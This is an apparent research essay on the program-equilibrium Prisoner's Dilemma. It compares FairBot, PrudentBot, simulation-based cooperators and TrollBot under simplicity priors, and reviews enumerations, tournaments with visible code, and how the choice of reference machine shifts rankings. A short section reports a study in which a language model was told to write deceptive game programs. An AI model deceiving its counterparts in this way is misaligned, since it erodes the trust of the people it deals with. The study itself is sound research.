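PrudentBot earns its extra 2 points only against conditional cooperators, but it has to compute in every meeting. With the weights above, the average penalty for computing may be no more than 0.0005 points per meeting. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes its agents as computationally intractable and lets them consult an oracle that determines what is provable.

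Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write code for a version of FairBot that limits the length of its proofs. A limit of ten characters is too short to prove even that DefectBot defects, while a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty in any reasonable proof language. They expect their results to also hold for practical verifiers, which do not search blindly.

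A designer can avoid some of this loss by defecting at once against any program whose code never reads its input. In the toy model of random instructions, such programs have half of the weight. The other half still triggers a search, so searching is worthwhile only if each search lowers the payoff by less than about 0.001 points.

There is also more doubt about whether PrudentBot can be a real program than about whether FairBot can. Barasz and colleagues, and later LaVictoire and colleagues, state that all of their agents have versions with bounded proof searches. But Critch and colleagues write that it is unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to establish this for every modal agent. Their caution seems reasonable for PrudentBot, because it relies on two proof systems at once.

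Even with unlimited computing, DefectBot would earn more than PrudentBot against some short programs. Let s be the weight of the programs that cooperate only with the exact text of DefectBot. DefectBot earns 5 from them and PrudentBot earns 1, which changes PrudentBot's lead to 2f − 4s. Because DefectBot is easy to describe, these programs may well be shorter than any program that simulates or reasons about the design.

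An equally short program does the reverse, defecting against DefectBot's exact text and cooperating with everything else. DefectBot earns 1 from it. PrudentBot earns only 3, because the program passes both of PrudentBot's tests and PrudentBot cooperates. PrudentBot's lead over DefectBot comes to 2f − 2s, which is positive only if f > s.

The designer can fix this by adding a line to PrudentBot that recognizes the second program and defects against it. That raises the payoff from 3 to 5, so the two effects of naming DefectBot cancel and the lead returns to 2f. The added line catches only the shortest version of the program, and catching other versions takes more lines or a more general test.

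### Cooperating by simulation

A program can cooperate conditionally without proof search. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed one such program, the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the counterpart. Otherwise it runs the counterpart with its own code as input and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, with a probability ε of stopping at every level. The level that stops cooperates, and each level above copies the one below, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's last move.

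If ε is too high, a counterpart can profit from the unconditional cooperation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives an upper limit of 2/3 for a version of the game with a temptation payoff of 4. With a temptation payoff of 5, the limit falls to 1/3. A counterpart that always defects earns 1 + 4ε, which exceeds 3 only when ε is above 1/2, but one that sometimes cooperates can exceed 3 at a lower ε. At ε = 0.4, a counterpart that cooperates five times out of six earns about 3.02.

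Low values of ε increase running time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that when two of these programs meet, each call leads to 1 − ε further calls on average. At ε = 0.01, there are about 99 nested runs per decision. Oesterheld suggested in the interview that a clever compiler could avoid most of these runs by recognizing that they will end in cooperation however many there are.

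A high ε lowers the payoff against DefectBot, which exploits unconditional cooperation. The ε-grounded FairBot earns 1 − ε from it instead of 1, a loss of εd overall. At ε = 0.01 and d = 1/16, the loss is about 0.0006 points, more than the 0.0005 gained from conditional cooperation. This excludes the much larger loss from cooperating with CooperateBot.

Even with the CooperateBot problem solved, the program earns more than DefectBot only if ε is below 2f/d. In the example, this limit is 1/128, which means about 127 nested runs whenever two such programs meet. If conditional cooperators were 1,000 bits longer than DefectBot, ε would have to be below 2^−999.

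Long chains of simulation also cause some counterparts to defect. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates the design for one second, copies the design's move if the simulation finishes, and defects if it does not. BudgetBot can cooperate, but it will time out and therefore defect against an ε-grounded FairBot with a very small ε.

Simulation also does worse than proof search against a counterpart that runs the design and returns the opposite move. DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot each earn 5 points from this counterpart. FairBot and PrudentBot defect by default because no proof exists that it cooperates with them. An ε-grounded FairBot tries to copy the counterpart's move, which is meant to be the opposite of its own, so each program cooperates about half the time, independently of the other. The ε-grounded FairBot therefore averages about 2.25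 points, 2.75 less than DefectBot.

Against a plain copier, the ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its counterpart, earns only 2 points more than DefectBot does. If copiers and contradictors were equally common, the FairBot would earn less than DefectBot overall, even with ε close to zero. Contradictors are probably somewhat rarer because they need an extra step to reverse the move. One extra bit is enough to put the FairBot ahead, but only by a thin margin.

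### Defecting against CooperateBot

In the example, exploiting CooperateBot is worth 2a, or 0.125 points, which is 256 times the reward for conditional cooperation, so a simulation-based design needs some way to do it. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* says there is no obvious way to generalize NicerBot, a close relative of the ε-grounded FairBot, into something like PrudentBot.

The simplest method, which Oesterheld mentions in the interview, is to check whether the counterpart ever reads the design's code and to defect if it never does. It is easy to see whether a program contains an instruction to read its input, but undecidable in general whether its output depends on that input. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* also checks for access instead of dependence, but for a different purpose. It penalizes programs that access their private random numbers, because it is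 undecidable in general whether the numbers affect the result.

The check misses programs that read the design and then ignore what they read. In the toy model these make up a third of constant programs, so a designer who relies on the check alone recovers about two thirds of the 2a.

A more thorough method adds PrudentBot's test by also running the counterpart against DefectBot. Extra simulations are normally dangerous because the calls can multiply without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this happens if each program simulates two others, since every call then produces 2 − 2ε new ones on average. A test against DefectBot avoids this problem because any nested run stops almost immediately when it reaches DefectBot.

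But it causes false alarms. An ε-grounded program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so now and then it looks like a CooperateBot. That sounds negligible, but when two of these testers meet there are about 1/ε nested levels, each with a chance ε of a false alarm, and one alarm makes every level above it defect. If p is the probability that the program cooperates with a copy of itself, then

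p = ε + (1 − ε)² p, so p = 1/(2 − ε).

The copies cooperate only about half the time, no matter how small ε is. If they run the test twice and defect only when the counterpart cooperates with DefectBot both times, they cooperate about 99% of the time at ε = 0.01.

Oesterheld proves that if PrudentBot requires its counterpart to be certain to defect against DefectBot, it defects against an ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates if it requires only that the counterpart defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no higher than 1 − ε. If simulators like this FairBot are the most common conditional cooperators, as their short code suggests, a PrudentBot without this tolerance would miss much of the reward for mutual cooperation.

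In the interview, Filan raised a more principled test, asking whether the counterpart would still cooperate if the design defected. One could add this test to a program that Critch and colleagues study, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the counterpart's. The new design would first look for a proof that the counterpart cooperates even if the design defects, and would defect if it found one. It follows that this design exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with its own copies.

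The design does not cooperate with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the design will cooperate. That would require proving that the design's first search fails, which Peano Arithmetic cannot do. Oesterheld foresaw an obstacle of this kind. Against the four counterparts in the table, the design scores no better than DefectBot.

Counterparts can also game tests of this sort. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a design that cooperates with anything that cooperates with CooperateBot. A counterpart can defeat it by recognizing opponents that ignore their input, cooperating with those and defecting against everyone else. The post concludes that a counterpart can spot any test against a naive strategy. Under a simplicity prior, this weakness matters less than it would in a tournament, because a counterpart that recognizes tests is longer than one that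 doesn't.

Oesterheld is not sure that exploiting CooperateBot is wise. He imagines an author who sometimes submits CooperateBot and sometimes submits a checker, a program that cooperates only with designs that cooperate with CooperateBot. If checkers have weight n and work by simulation, FairBot earns 3 from them and PrudentBot earns 1, so PrudentBot's lead over FairBot shrinks from 2a to 2a − 2n. The lead disappears only if checkers are as common as CooperateBot. A length-based prior nearly rules this out, because a checker has to contain CooperateBot's code or a description of it, but checkers might be that common in a population of deliberately designed programs.

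### Giving in to TrollBot

A design that provably cooperates with DefectBot to get TrollBot's cooperation gains at most 4t and loses d, so it makes a net gain only if t > d/4. If TrollBot has the same weight as FairBot in the example, the loss is 64 times the gain. The design also loses 2 points against every PrudentBot, because PrudentBots defect against designs that cooperate with DefectBot.

A designer might look for a way to get TrollBot's cooperation with a smaller loss. TrollBot's code refers to one particular text of DefectBot, and the design only has to cooperate with that text. Some TrollBots refer to a DefectBot followed by a million blank characters. Under weights of 2^−ℓ(q), the design will practically never meet that padded text, so it loses almost nothing by cooperating with it. The TrollBots that refer to it are not much rarer than the ordinary kind, because they can describe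 the padding in a few bits. Weights based on Kolmogorov complexity largely close this loophole, since padding barely reduces a program's weight.

The loophole gains nothing, even under weights based on length. Swapping TrollBot's two responses gives a program of exactly the same length, which defects if it can prove that the design cooperates with DefectBot and cooperates otherwise. PrudentBot earns 5 from this program, while a design that cooperates with DefectBot to win TrollBot's cooperation earns 1. Such a design loses whatever it gains from any version of TrollBot when it faces the same version with the responses swapped, and it also loses points by cooperating with DefectBot.

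This is a better answer to TrollBot than the threshold of d/4 because it doesn't depend on TrollBot being a long program. But it assumes that the prior treats rewarding an agent for cooperating with DefectBot and punishing it for doing so alike. A designer with evidence that real counterparts reward this cooperation more often than they punish it would have to go back to the threshold.

### Whether a best design exists

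These comparisons cover only designs that someone has already thought of. Barasz and colleagues liken their negative results to those of Luca Anderlini and David Canning, who showed that optimal play is impossible for computing machines that can read each other's code. Those results concern doing well against every counterpart, which is a stronger requirement than doing well on average. Designs can come as close as we like to meeting the weaker requirement.

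The weights add up to no more than 1, so for any δ > 0 we can choose a finite number N of counterparts that leaves the others with a combined weight of at most δ. A design scores 0, 1, 3 or 5 points against each counterpart, so there are at most 4^N possible lists of scores against the chosen N, and some design has the highest achievable weighted total against them. The remaining counterparts can add at most 5δ to any design's weighted score, so no other design can beat this one by more than 5δ.

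There may be no best design, even if designs can come arbitrarily close to the upper limit on earnings. Suppose that for every number k, the population includes a program that cooperates only with designs whose code ends in at least k blank characters. Adding one more blank to a design always gains the cooperation of one more counterpart, so every design has a better one. The full prior also contains programs that punish trailing blanks, so this example doesn't settle whether a best design exists under that prior, and the question seems to be open.

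Finding a nearly best design is harder than proving that one exists. Some counterparts run a long computation and then copy the design's move. If the computation ends, the design should cooperate and earn 3 instead of 1. If it runs forever, the counterpart counts as a defector and the design should defect. Choosing correctly against all such counterparts would require solving the halting problem.

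A design could instead include a list of the right moves against the most common counterparts. But there may be up to about a million programs of 20 bits or less, and much longer programs still matter because the prior's tails fall off slowly. The list would also complicate the design, and Filan observed in the interview that complicated programs are harder for others to prove things about. A FairBot with a limited search would defect against a design whose cooperation takes too long to prove.

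The halting problem does not arise if the population contains only modal agents. Their moves against each other follow from provability logic, and LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that calculates them efficiently. A designer can therefore compute exactly what any modal agent would earn against a finite list of others, weighted by length. But such a population excludes copiers, contradictors and servants of DefectBot, which are some of the shortest programs that respond to a design.

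## Results against every small program, and against programs people and language models write

Nobody seems to have run every short program against every other in a game where each reads the other's code. The nearest experiments use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two programs play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. In most of these experiments, the programs see only moves, not code. PrudentBot can check from its counterpart's code whether the counterpart would cooperate with DefectBot, but a strategy that sees only moves has to defect to test this, and some counterparts respond by defecting in every later round.

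### Every machine with two or three states

In *Games between Programs* (2026), Stephen Wolfram had finite-state machines play the repeated game without reading each other's code. These machines are among the simplest programs that can react to input. Each state specifies a move, and the counterpart's last move determines the next state. Two states are enough for tit-for-tat and for grim trigger, which cooperates until the counterpart first defects and then defects forever.

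Of the 64 possible two-state machines, many behave identically, so Wolfram counts 22 distinct ones. He played them all against each other and averaged the payoffs. Grim trigger did best, averaging about −0.87 per round on a scale where payoffs closer to zero are better. Tit-for-tat ranked far lower.

Grim trigger probably wins because every machine in this field has a twin with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. A player who defects forever therefore meets cooperation half the time on average. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this earns 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation, so grim trigger loses nothing on average when it stops cooperating. Tit-for-tat keeps returning to cooperation, even with machines that would have kept cooperating with a defector.

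The ranking depends on the length of the match. Grim trigger takes the lead only after 13 rounds. Until then it trails a machine whose average stays at exactly −1, the score an unconditional defector would get in such a field. Among the 956 distinct three-state machines, the order at the top takes more than 500 rounds to settle. Defection would win in a single round without code reading, so the long match partly substitutes for the code reading in a program game.

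Wolfram also matched machines of different sizes. The table shows the best mean payoff he found for a machine of one size against all machines of another.

| States in the player's machine | States in the opponents' machines | Best mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −0.87 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.885 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.77 |
| 10 | 2 | −0.73 |

Larger machines do only modestly better against small ones. The best four-state machine behaves differently from the best three-state machine against only two of the 22 opponents. Wolfram found the ten-state machine through 1,000 steps of random mutation, keeping only changes that did not lower the payoff, so a better one may exist.

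He describes how a large machine does this in matching pennies, a simpler game where one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. A ten-state machine beat all 22 two-state machines by settling into different groups of states against different opponents, so in effect it contained a list of the right responses. Its average payoff fell from the maximum of 1 to about 0.6 against the 956 three-state machines, many of which the list did not cover.

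The winning strategy also depends on the kind of program. Wolfram repeated the exercise with 16 cellular automata, which are rules that update a row of cells step by step, in this case starting from the counterpart's past moves. A different strategy, rule 13, won the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a mean payoff of −1 and fairly simple behaviour. When he ran a larger set of automata against these 16, high payoffs tended to go with simple behaviour. He found no strong link between payoff and simplicity of behaviour among three-state machines playing matching pennies.

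### Counting strategies or counting codings

Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu, a group in Lille, did much of this kind of systematic study in the 1990s, though Wolfram writes that, as far as he could tell, nobody had done it before him. In *Complete Classes of Strategies for the Classical Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1998), they ran what they called complete classes, each containing every strategy that fits a given template. One class holds all 512 codings of a certain kind of two-state automaton, which include every strategy in Wolfram's two-state field. As in Wolfram's study, the strategies could see past moves but no code.

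Beaufils and colleagues ranked strategies by an evolutionary contest instead of by average payoff. Each strategy's share of the next generation was proportional to its score in the current one, and the process continued until the population settled. The winner among the 512 strategies was a version of tit-for-tat that ignores the first defection. Ordinary tit-for-tat came 31st and grim trigger 32nd.

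The researchers also tested their own strategy, gradual, which answers the n-th defection with n defections and then cooperates twice. It came first when they added it to the class of 512. In a class of 1,024 strategies, gradual came 6th, tit-for-tat 13th and grim trigger 37th. But in a class of 64, tit-for-tat came 2nd and gradual 5th. They take these results as evidence against the common advice that a good strategy should be simple.

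Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ranked strategies by both round robin and evolutionary contest, again without letting them read each other's code. Their smallest class contains the 32 codings of strategies that look only at each player's last move. In the round robin, where every strategy plays every other for 1,000 rounds and the highest total wins, always-defect came first. In the evolutionary contest it lost its lead, and grim trigger and tit-for-tat did well. Mathieu and Delahaye explain that always-defect exploits strategies that do not react to defection, and once those have died out it earns too little to survive.

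In larger classes, the winners of the evolutionary contest mostly combined tit-for-tat with grim trigger. One new strategy plays tit-for-tat until the counterpart defects twice in a row, then defects forever. It also did very well in a field of 5,021 strategies, most of them random samples from classes with longer memories. Match length mattered less than in Wolfram's study. In one mixed field, the same ten strategies led at every match length above ten rounds, and their order stopped changing at 60 rounds.

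The round robin measures expected payoff against a fixed prior, so a designer who wants to maximize that payoff should use its results. The evolutionary contest is more relevant if counterparts have already survived competition with each other, as in the later generations of the Darwin-Wallace distribution.

Always-defect won Mathieu and Delahaye's smallest round robin, and grim trigger won Wolfram's. Wolfram enters each distinct strategy once, while Mathieu and Delahaye leave duplicates in, so four of their 32 entrants are always-defect. Of the several differences between the two fields, this one matters especially for a simplicity prior.

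We can work out how much duplicates matter for Wolfram's two-state machines, though this is a short derivation and not a published result. Of the 64 wirings, 20 always cooperate and 20 always defect, which leaves 24 for all other strategies. The averages below are for long matches with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Field | Grim trigger | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| 22 distinct machines, counted once each | 3.27 | 3 |
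| All 64 wirings | 2.5 | 3 |

All 64 wirings have the same number of states, so a prior based on length would give them roughly equal weight. Always-defect would therefore rank above grim trigger. Like FairBot in the theoretical ranking, grim trigger ranks lower because it doesn't exploit unconditional cooperators.

### Tournaments with visible source code

The best-known sets of submitted programs come from two tournaments of the repeated game that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The programs could not read each other's code. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) lists 13 strategies in the first tournament and 64 in the second. Tit-for-tat won both. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs running again, and tit-for-tat won once more.

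Wolfram writes that he was always suspicious of Axelrod's result because the field consisted of whatever people happened to submit. Tit-for-tat's low rank in Wolfram's own field gives that suspicion some support. But if people will write the counterparts, a designer needs to know about the programs people submit.

In 2013, readers of LessWrong held a tournament that was much closer to the program game. Each of the 21 entries was a Scheme function that received the other program's source code and had ten seconds to return a move. Each pair played one round. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three entries ignored the source code and chose their moves at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected about 80% of the time and scored 39 points, while the next two cooperated half the time and scored 38 and 36.

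Random programs can mislead a counterpart that decides by simulating them. The simulated copy may cooperate, which persuades the simulator to cooperate, and then the real program defects. But luck also played a large part in the results, because each pair played only one round. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, Sy's program came third with an average of 35.0 points, behind entries by the users Quinn (37.1) and selbram (36.2).

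Both of the new leaders defected almost unconditionally. Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBot and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting, so that a program trying to simulate it would run out of time. Selbram's program was built to imitate its counterpart if the counterpart passed a technical check, but it defected in every match of the original tournament. Selbram had expected more opponents that used simulation, and more mutual cooperation with them.

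Three people submitted CooperateBots, which averaged about 26 points, near the bottom. One had noticed that the discussion before the contest was mostly about securing cooperation, and guessed that the other programs would cooperate with a CooperateBot even if they failed to cooperate with each other. Another had simulated the strategies under discussion and found that CooperateBot did fairly well. This person also didn't know Scheme well enough to write the alternatives.

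A user called nshepperd wrote a variant of PrudentBot that used simulation instead of proofs. The original design exploited CooperateBot, but nshepperd removed that behavior because it would make some other programs defect. nshepperd later thought this was probably a mistake, since the field included three CooperateBots. The program also crashed when it simulated certain opponents, so its score is weak evidence of how good the design is.

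The simplest program that read its counterpart's source looked for words such as "quine", "eval" and "thread", and finished last. Several of the more ambitious programs simulated their counterparts and tried to outwit other simulators. One reader concluded that the people who worked hardest had planned for opponents who also worked hard, and so had neglected the very simple programs that made up much of the field. One entrant agreed that there were fewer complex programs than they had expected, but said the failure to exploit simple ones was partly a side effect of tricks aimed at complex ones.

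A later contest on the forecasting site Manifold, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, invited JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Each pair played between 1 and 100 rounds, and each program could see the other's code, its identification number and their history together. The organizer, Isaac King, received 62 submissions, of which 42 passed the checks for errors and rule-breaking. Mutual cooperation was worth 2 points in this game, so 42 CooperateBots would have scored 84 each.

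Only the winner, by a user called Multicore, did better than that.

| Program | Place | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multicore's simulator | 1 | 85 |
| Benjamin Cosman's program with fixed responses to known opponents | 2 | 80 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 66 |
| DefectBot | 26 | 57 |
| CooperateBot | 42 | 42 |

Multicore's program simulates what the counterpart will do now, and what it would do in the next two rounds if Multicore's program defected twice. If the simulated moves are "cooperate, defect, defect", it plays tit-for-tat, and otherwise it defects. It therefore exploits CooperateBot, protects itself from DefectBot and cooperates with programs that punish defection, much as PrudentBot does. It simulates the counterpart playing against tit-for-tat, because simulating a match against Multicore's own program could lead to an endless regress. It also ensures that the counterpart cannot distinguish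 the simulation from a real match, since some entries behaved differently when simulated.

Some entries were servants in the sense of ServantOfX, cooperating only with programs that had particular identification numbers. These numbers had only one or two digits here, so even a servant of a long program could be short. The winner had four servants, which Multicore had not arranged. A user called roma had submitted three, explaining that the surest way to profit was to pick a good program, help it win and bet on it. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without the servants' help.

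Programs that read their counterpart's code usually did not analyze what it does. Among 18 public entries whose code the market lists, four respond to surface features of the counterpart's text. One cooperates if the text is longer than 15 characters, another cooperates if it contains "r = 1" (the command to cooperate), a third defects if it contains "Math" (a sign of random numbers), and the fourth counts ones and zeros. Only two entries simulate the counterpart. Six use only past moves, and four always play the same move.

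A surface test can also help a more capable program decide whether to simulate its opponent. In *The Darwin Game*, a tournament with a related repeated game, one entrant simulated only opponents with at most two opening brackets in their code. Longer code might be slow, or contain a trap that would disqualify any program that ran it.

### Programs from language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write the programs. They first tested whether models can predict what such programs do, by giving each model the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each strategy would cooperate with a CooperateBot in all ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also replaced all the other names in the code with random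 strings. Models did worse on strategies that use random numbers. Today's models are much stronger than the ones tested.

The main experiment used Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Two copies of the model each wrote a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds against each other, with access to each other's source code and past moves. Each copy then saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program for the next match. A run consisted of ten such matches, and the researchers repeated it ten times.

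The prompts gave the model one of three goals: to maximize its score, to maximize it as cooperatively as possible without deceiving the opponent, or to maximize it using deception where that helped.

The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match, and much less after that. They became simpler from match to match as the model replaced code analysis with variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to past moves. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, programs mostly became more complex, so the trend towards simplicity depends on the game.

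The model still responded to its opponent. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated only 9.9% of the strategic responses after the first match as independent of the opponent's previous program. The model could read that program between matches and rewrite its own, so there was less need for its programs to read code during play. The first match is therefore better evidence about one-shot program games.

All three kinds of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. The researchers used the average scores to model a population in which successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable. In the coin game, the plain score-maximizers took over.

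Tit-for-tat is famous, so the model's training data almost certainly included many descriptions of it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that this literature may have influenced the programs. The move towards tit-for-tat could therefore reflect what people have written about the game as much as the model's reasoning about the results.

### Comparing the fields with the prior

Submitted programs do not look like draws weighted by length. The winning program on Manifold uses all 240 characters, while the program that always defects needs only six. Even if each extra character only halved a program's prior probability, the short program would be 2^234 times as likely as the long one, yet both appeared in a field of 42. Constant programs are also far less common among submissions than in the toy model of random instructions, where they make up at least three quarters of programs. Only three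 of the 21 entries on LessWrong were plain CooperateBots and none was a plain DefectBot, although a few others ignored their opponent's code and played at random.

People also don't treat the two moves alike. Manifold's field contained many versions of tit-for-tat, because people know it and expect it to work. Few people would submit its equally short opposite, which cooperates after a defection and defects after cooperation. This weakens the argument that programs which reward cooperation with DefectBot cancel out programs which punish it, since one kind may be much more common if people write the counterparts.

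The prior is more accurate about how little most counterparts reason. On LessWrong, designers who prepared for sophisticated opponents met many programs that returned a constant, chose at random or looked for a particular word. Handling such programs well helped in both tournaments with visible code. The winner on Manifold did so and also cooperated with reciprocators, as PrudentBot would. The single-round tournament gives less support to conditional cooperation, since the two programs with the best average scores mostly defected.

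These tournaments are weak evidence about which design has the highest expected payoff. Entrants were competing for first place, which can reward lowering a rival's score. Quinn's nine-second delay was meant to lower opponents' scores, because an opponent that timed out scored 0 instead of 1. The fields were also small, so a few servants or CooperateBots could change the ranking. The experiments with language models allowed more control over the field, but one model wrote all the programs in the main experiment, using three sets of instructions.

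The enumerations avoid these problems because nobody chooses the entrants, but none of their strategies reads code. They therefore cannot show how often a short program would copy, contradict or reason about its counterpart, and those frequencies determine the reward for conditional cooperation.

Enumerating programs that can read each other's code looks feasible on a small scale. There are 65,536 strings of 16 bits, and running each as a program against every other would take about 4.3 billion matches. Mathieu and Delahaye's contest between 2,048 strategies took about 4.2 billion rounds of play. If the language had a built-in command for running the counterpart, 16 bits might be enough for programs that copy the counterpart's move or do the opposite, but not for a FairBot that searches for proofs, unless the language also supplied the proof search.

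## How the choice of reference machine changes the answer

Whether a copier or a FairBot fits into 16 bits depends on which commands the language supplies. Every weight 2^−ℓ(q) in the designer's formula also depends on the language, because program length is defined only relative to a reference machine. Changing the machine can change which design scores highest, and sometimes a very small change is enough. The choice of machine wouldn't matter if it only rescaled all the scores.

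### The invariance theorem

Suppose machine V can run any program q written for machine U when q is preceded by a fixed translator c bits long. Every program for U then has an equivalent on V that is c bits longer, so a behaviour's weight on V is at least 2^−c times its weight on U. If a translator of at most c bits also exists in the other direction, no behaviour's weight differs by more than a factor of 2^c between the two machines. This is the invariance theorem, which is usually stated as a bound of c bits on the difference between K_U(x) and K_V(x), the complexities of any x on the two machines.

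*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the example of Lisp and Python, for which the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. The invariance theorem applies to machines that can read a translator followed by any unchanged program, a property that *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) credits to Solomonoff. Some machines can compute every computable function but lack this property, such as one whose programs must be long runs of 1s.

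Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* why the theorem is enough for predicting a long sequence. If a computable rule determines the sequence, the number of errors Solomonoff's method makes is at most some multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine adds only a constant to this limit. With a 1,000-bit translator, the constant is some multiple of 1,000 errors, which hardly matters over a billion predictions.

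*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends the argument to trained models. If a model has learned to predict data from one machine's prior, its average guarantee keeps the same form under another machine's prior, however long the prediction continues. But the bound multiplies the model's training error by 4^c, where c is the length in bits of the translator between the machines. Even a ten-bit translator gives a factor of about a million.

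A designer who submits only one program has no long run over which the constant c could become negligible. (The results on program games below are short derivations, not published results, unless an author is named.) Since no payoff is negative, changing the machine can raise or lower a design's score V(p) by a factor of at most 2^c, so one design is sure to stay ahead of another only if it scores more than 4^c times as high. Designs that nobody can exploit, such as DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, earn between 1 and 5 points from every counterpart, so none of them can score more than five times as much as another. If the translator is two bits long, 4^c is 16, and the theorem can't guarantee that any ranking among these designs survives a change of machine.

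Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the effect of changing machines depends on whether we fix the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and then study longer and longer sequences, the complexity per bit becomes the same on both. If we fix a sequence and then choose the machines, the difference in its complexity "can be literally anything". A designer is in the second situation, because the plausible counterparts are already given and no more data will arrive before the designer chooses a design.

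### A two-bit change that makes any design the best

For any program X, we can build a new machine on which the codewords 0 and 10 both run ServantOfX, which cooperates with the exact code of X and defects against everything else. All other programs start with 11, and 11 followed by q does whatever q did on the old machine. The designs are still written in the old language, so the change affects only the lengths of counterparts. The new machine can still run every program the old one could, with at most two extra bits for each.

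| Codeword | Counterpart | Weight | X earns at least | Any other design earns at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ServantOfX | 1/2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | ServantOfX | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 11q | q, as before | at most 1/4 in total | 0 | 1.25 |
| Total | | | 2.25 | 2.00 |

For any program X, there is a reference machine under which X beats every other design by at least a quarter of a point. Some machine therefore makes CooperateBot the best design, and another does the same for a program that cooperates only when its counterpart's code contains an even number of ones.

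Lengthening every old program by one bit is often enough to change which design comes first. Suppose the new machine runs ServantOfX when given the one-bit program 0, and runs q when given 1 followed by q. The program 0 then has half of the weight, and against it X scores at least 2 points more than every rival. The old programs share the other half, which halves any lead a rival had over X. X therefore comes first if it was less than 2 points behind the best design on the old machine.

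Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes a similar machine. On an ordinary machine, random code prints a given string of a million coin tosses with a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. On Müller's altered machine, the program 0 prints that string, and the program 1 followed by y runs y, so random code prints the string with a probability of more than 1/2. The altered machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine can imitate the altered one only after reading the whole string. The two-bit construction is just as lopsided, because old programs grow by only two bits while ServantOfX shrinks from a length of roughly K(X) plus a constant to one bit.

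No real language would reserve three quarters of its weight for programs that favor one design, but much less can reverse a close ranking. In the earlier example with four counterparts, CooperateBot and DefectBot take 4 bits each, FairBot takes 12, and PrudentBot leads DefectBot by 2f, or about 0.0005 points. These programs use only about an eighth of the available weight, so the language can add another 12-bit codeword without lengthening the existing ones. If it assigns that codeword to a program that cooperates only with DefectBot's exact text, DefectBot earns 5 from that program and PrudentBot earns 1, which puts DefectBot ahead by about 0.0005.

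PrudentBot's lead over FairBot is much more secure. It comes from exploiting CooperateBot and equals 2a, or 0.125 points. To overturn it in the same way, a program that cooperates only with FairBot would have to be 3 bits or shorter, which is shorter than CooperateBot. A designer can therefore be fairly confident that, across ordinary languages, exploiting unconditional cooperators raises the expected score under a simplicity prior. Whether cooperating with conditional cooperators also raises it can depend on a single obscure command.

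### Admitting only behavioural counterparts

ServantOfX responds to the text of X, so a designer might try to repair the prior by admitting only counterparts that respond only to behaviour. This excludes ServantOfX, but a similar construction still works for modal agents that behave differently. Barasz and colleagues proved that for any two such agents X and Y, some modal agent Z cooperates with X and defects against Y. If the codewords 0 and 10 run Z instead of ServantOfX, X's expected payoff is at least 2.25 and Y's is at most 2.00. Swapping X and Y gives another machine on which Y does better.

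One possible counterpart program, Z, cooperates only if it finds a proof that the design it faces cooperates with CooperateBot. Z therefore cooperates with FairBot but not with PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot. A reference machine with a very short code for Z gives it a large prior weight, and so ranks FairBot above PrudentBot.

The argument also works for any finite list of modal agents that behave differently from one another. For each rival of X on the list, take a modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against that rival. Then let Z cooperate only if all of these agents would cooperate. Z is also a modal agent, because the definition lets a modal agent consult simpler ones. A suitable reference machine can therefore make any design on the list score higher than the others on it. This result is weaker than the original, because Z may also cooperate with designs outside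 the list, and one of those could score higher than X.

A tiny change of machine can again be enough to change the answer. Earlier we compared FairBot with three equally short variants, one of which cooperates if it finds a proof that the design defects. DefectBot earns 5 against this variant and PrudentBot earns 1. Across all four programs, PrudentBot leads DefectBot by 2f. If the language has an idiom that makes this variant one bit shorter, the variant's weight doubles and DefectBot leads by 2f instead.

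### Leike and Hutter's result for single agents

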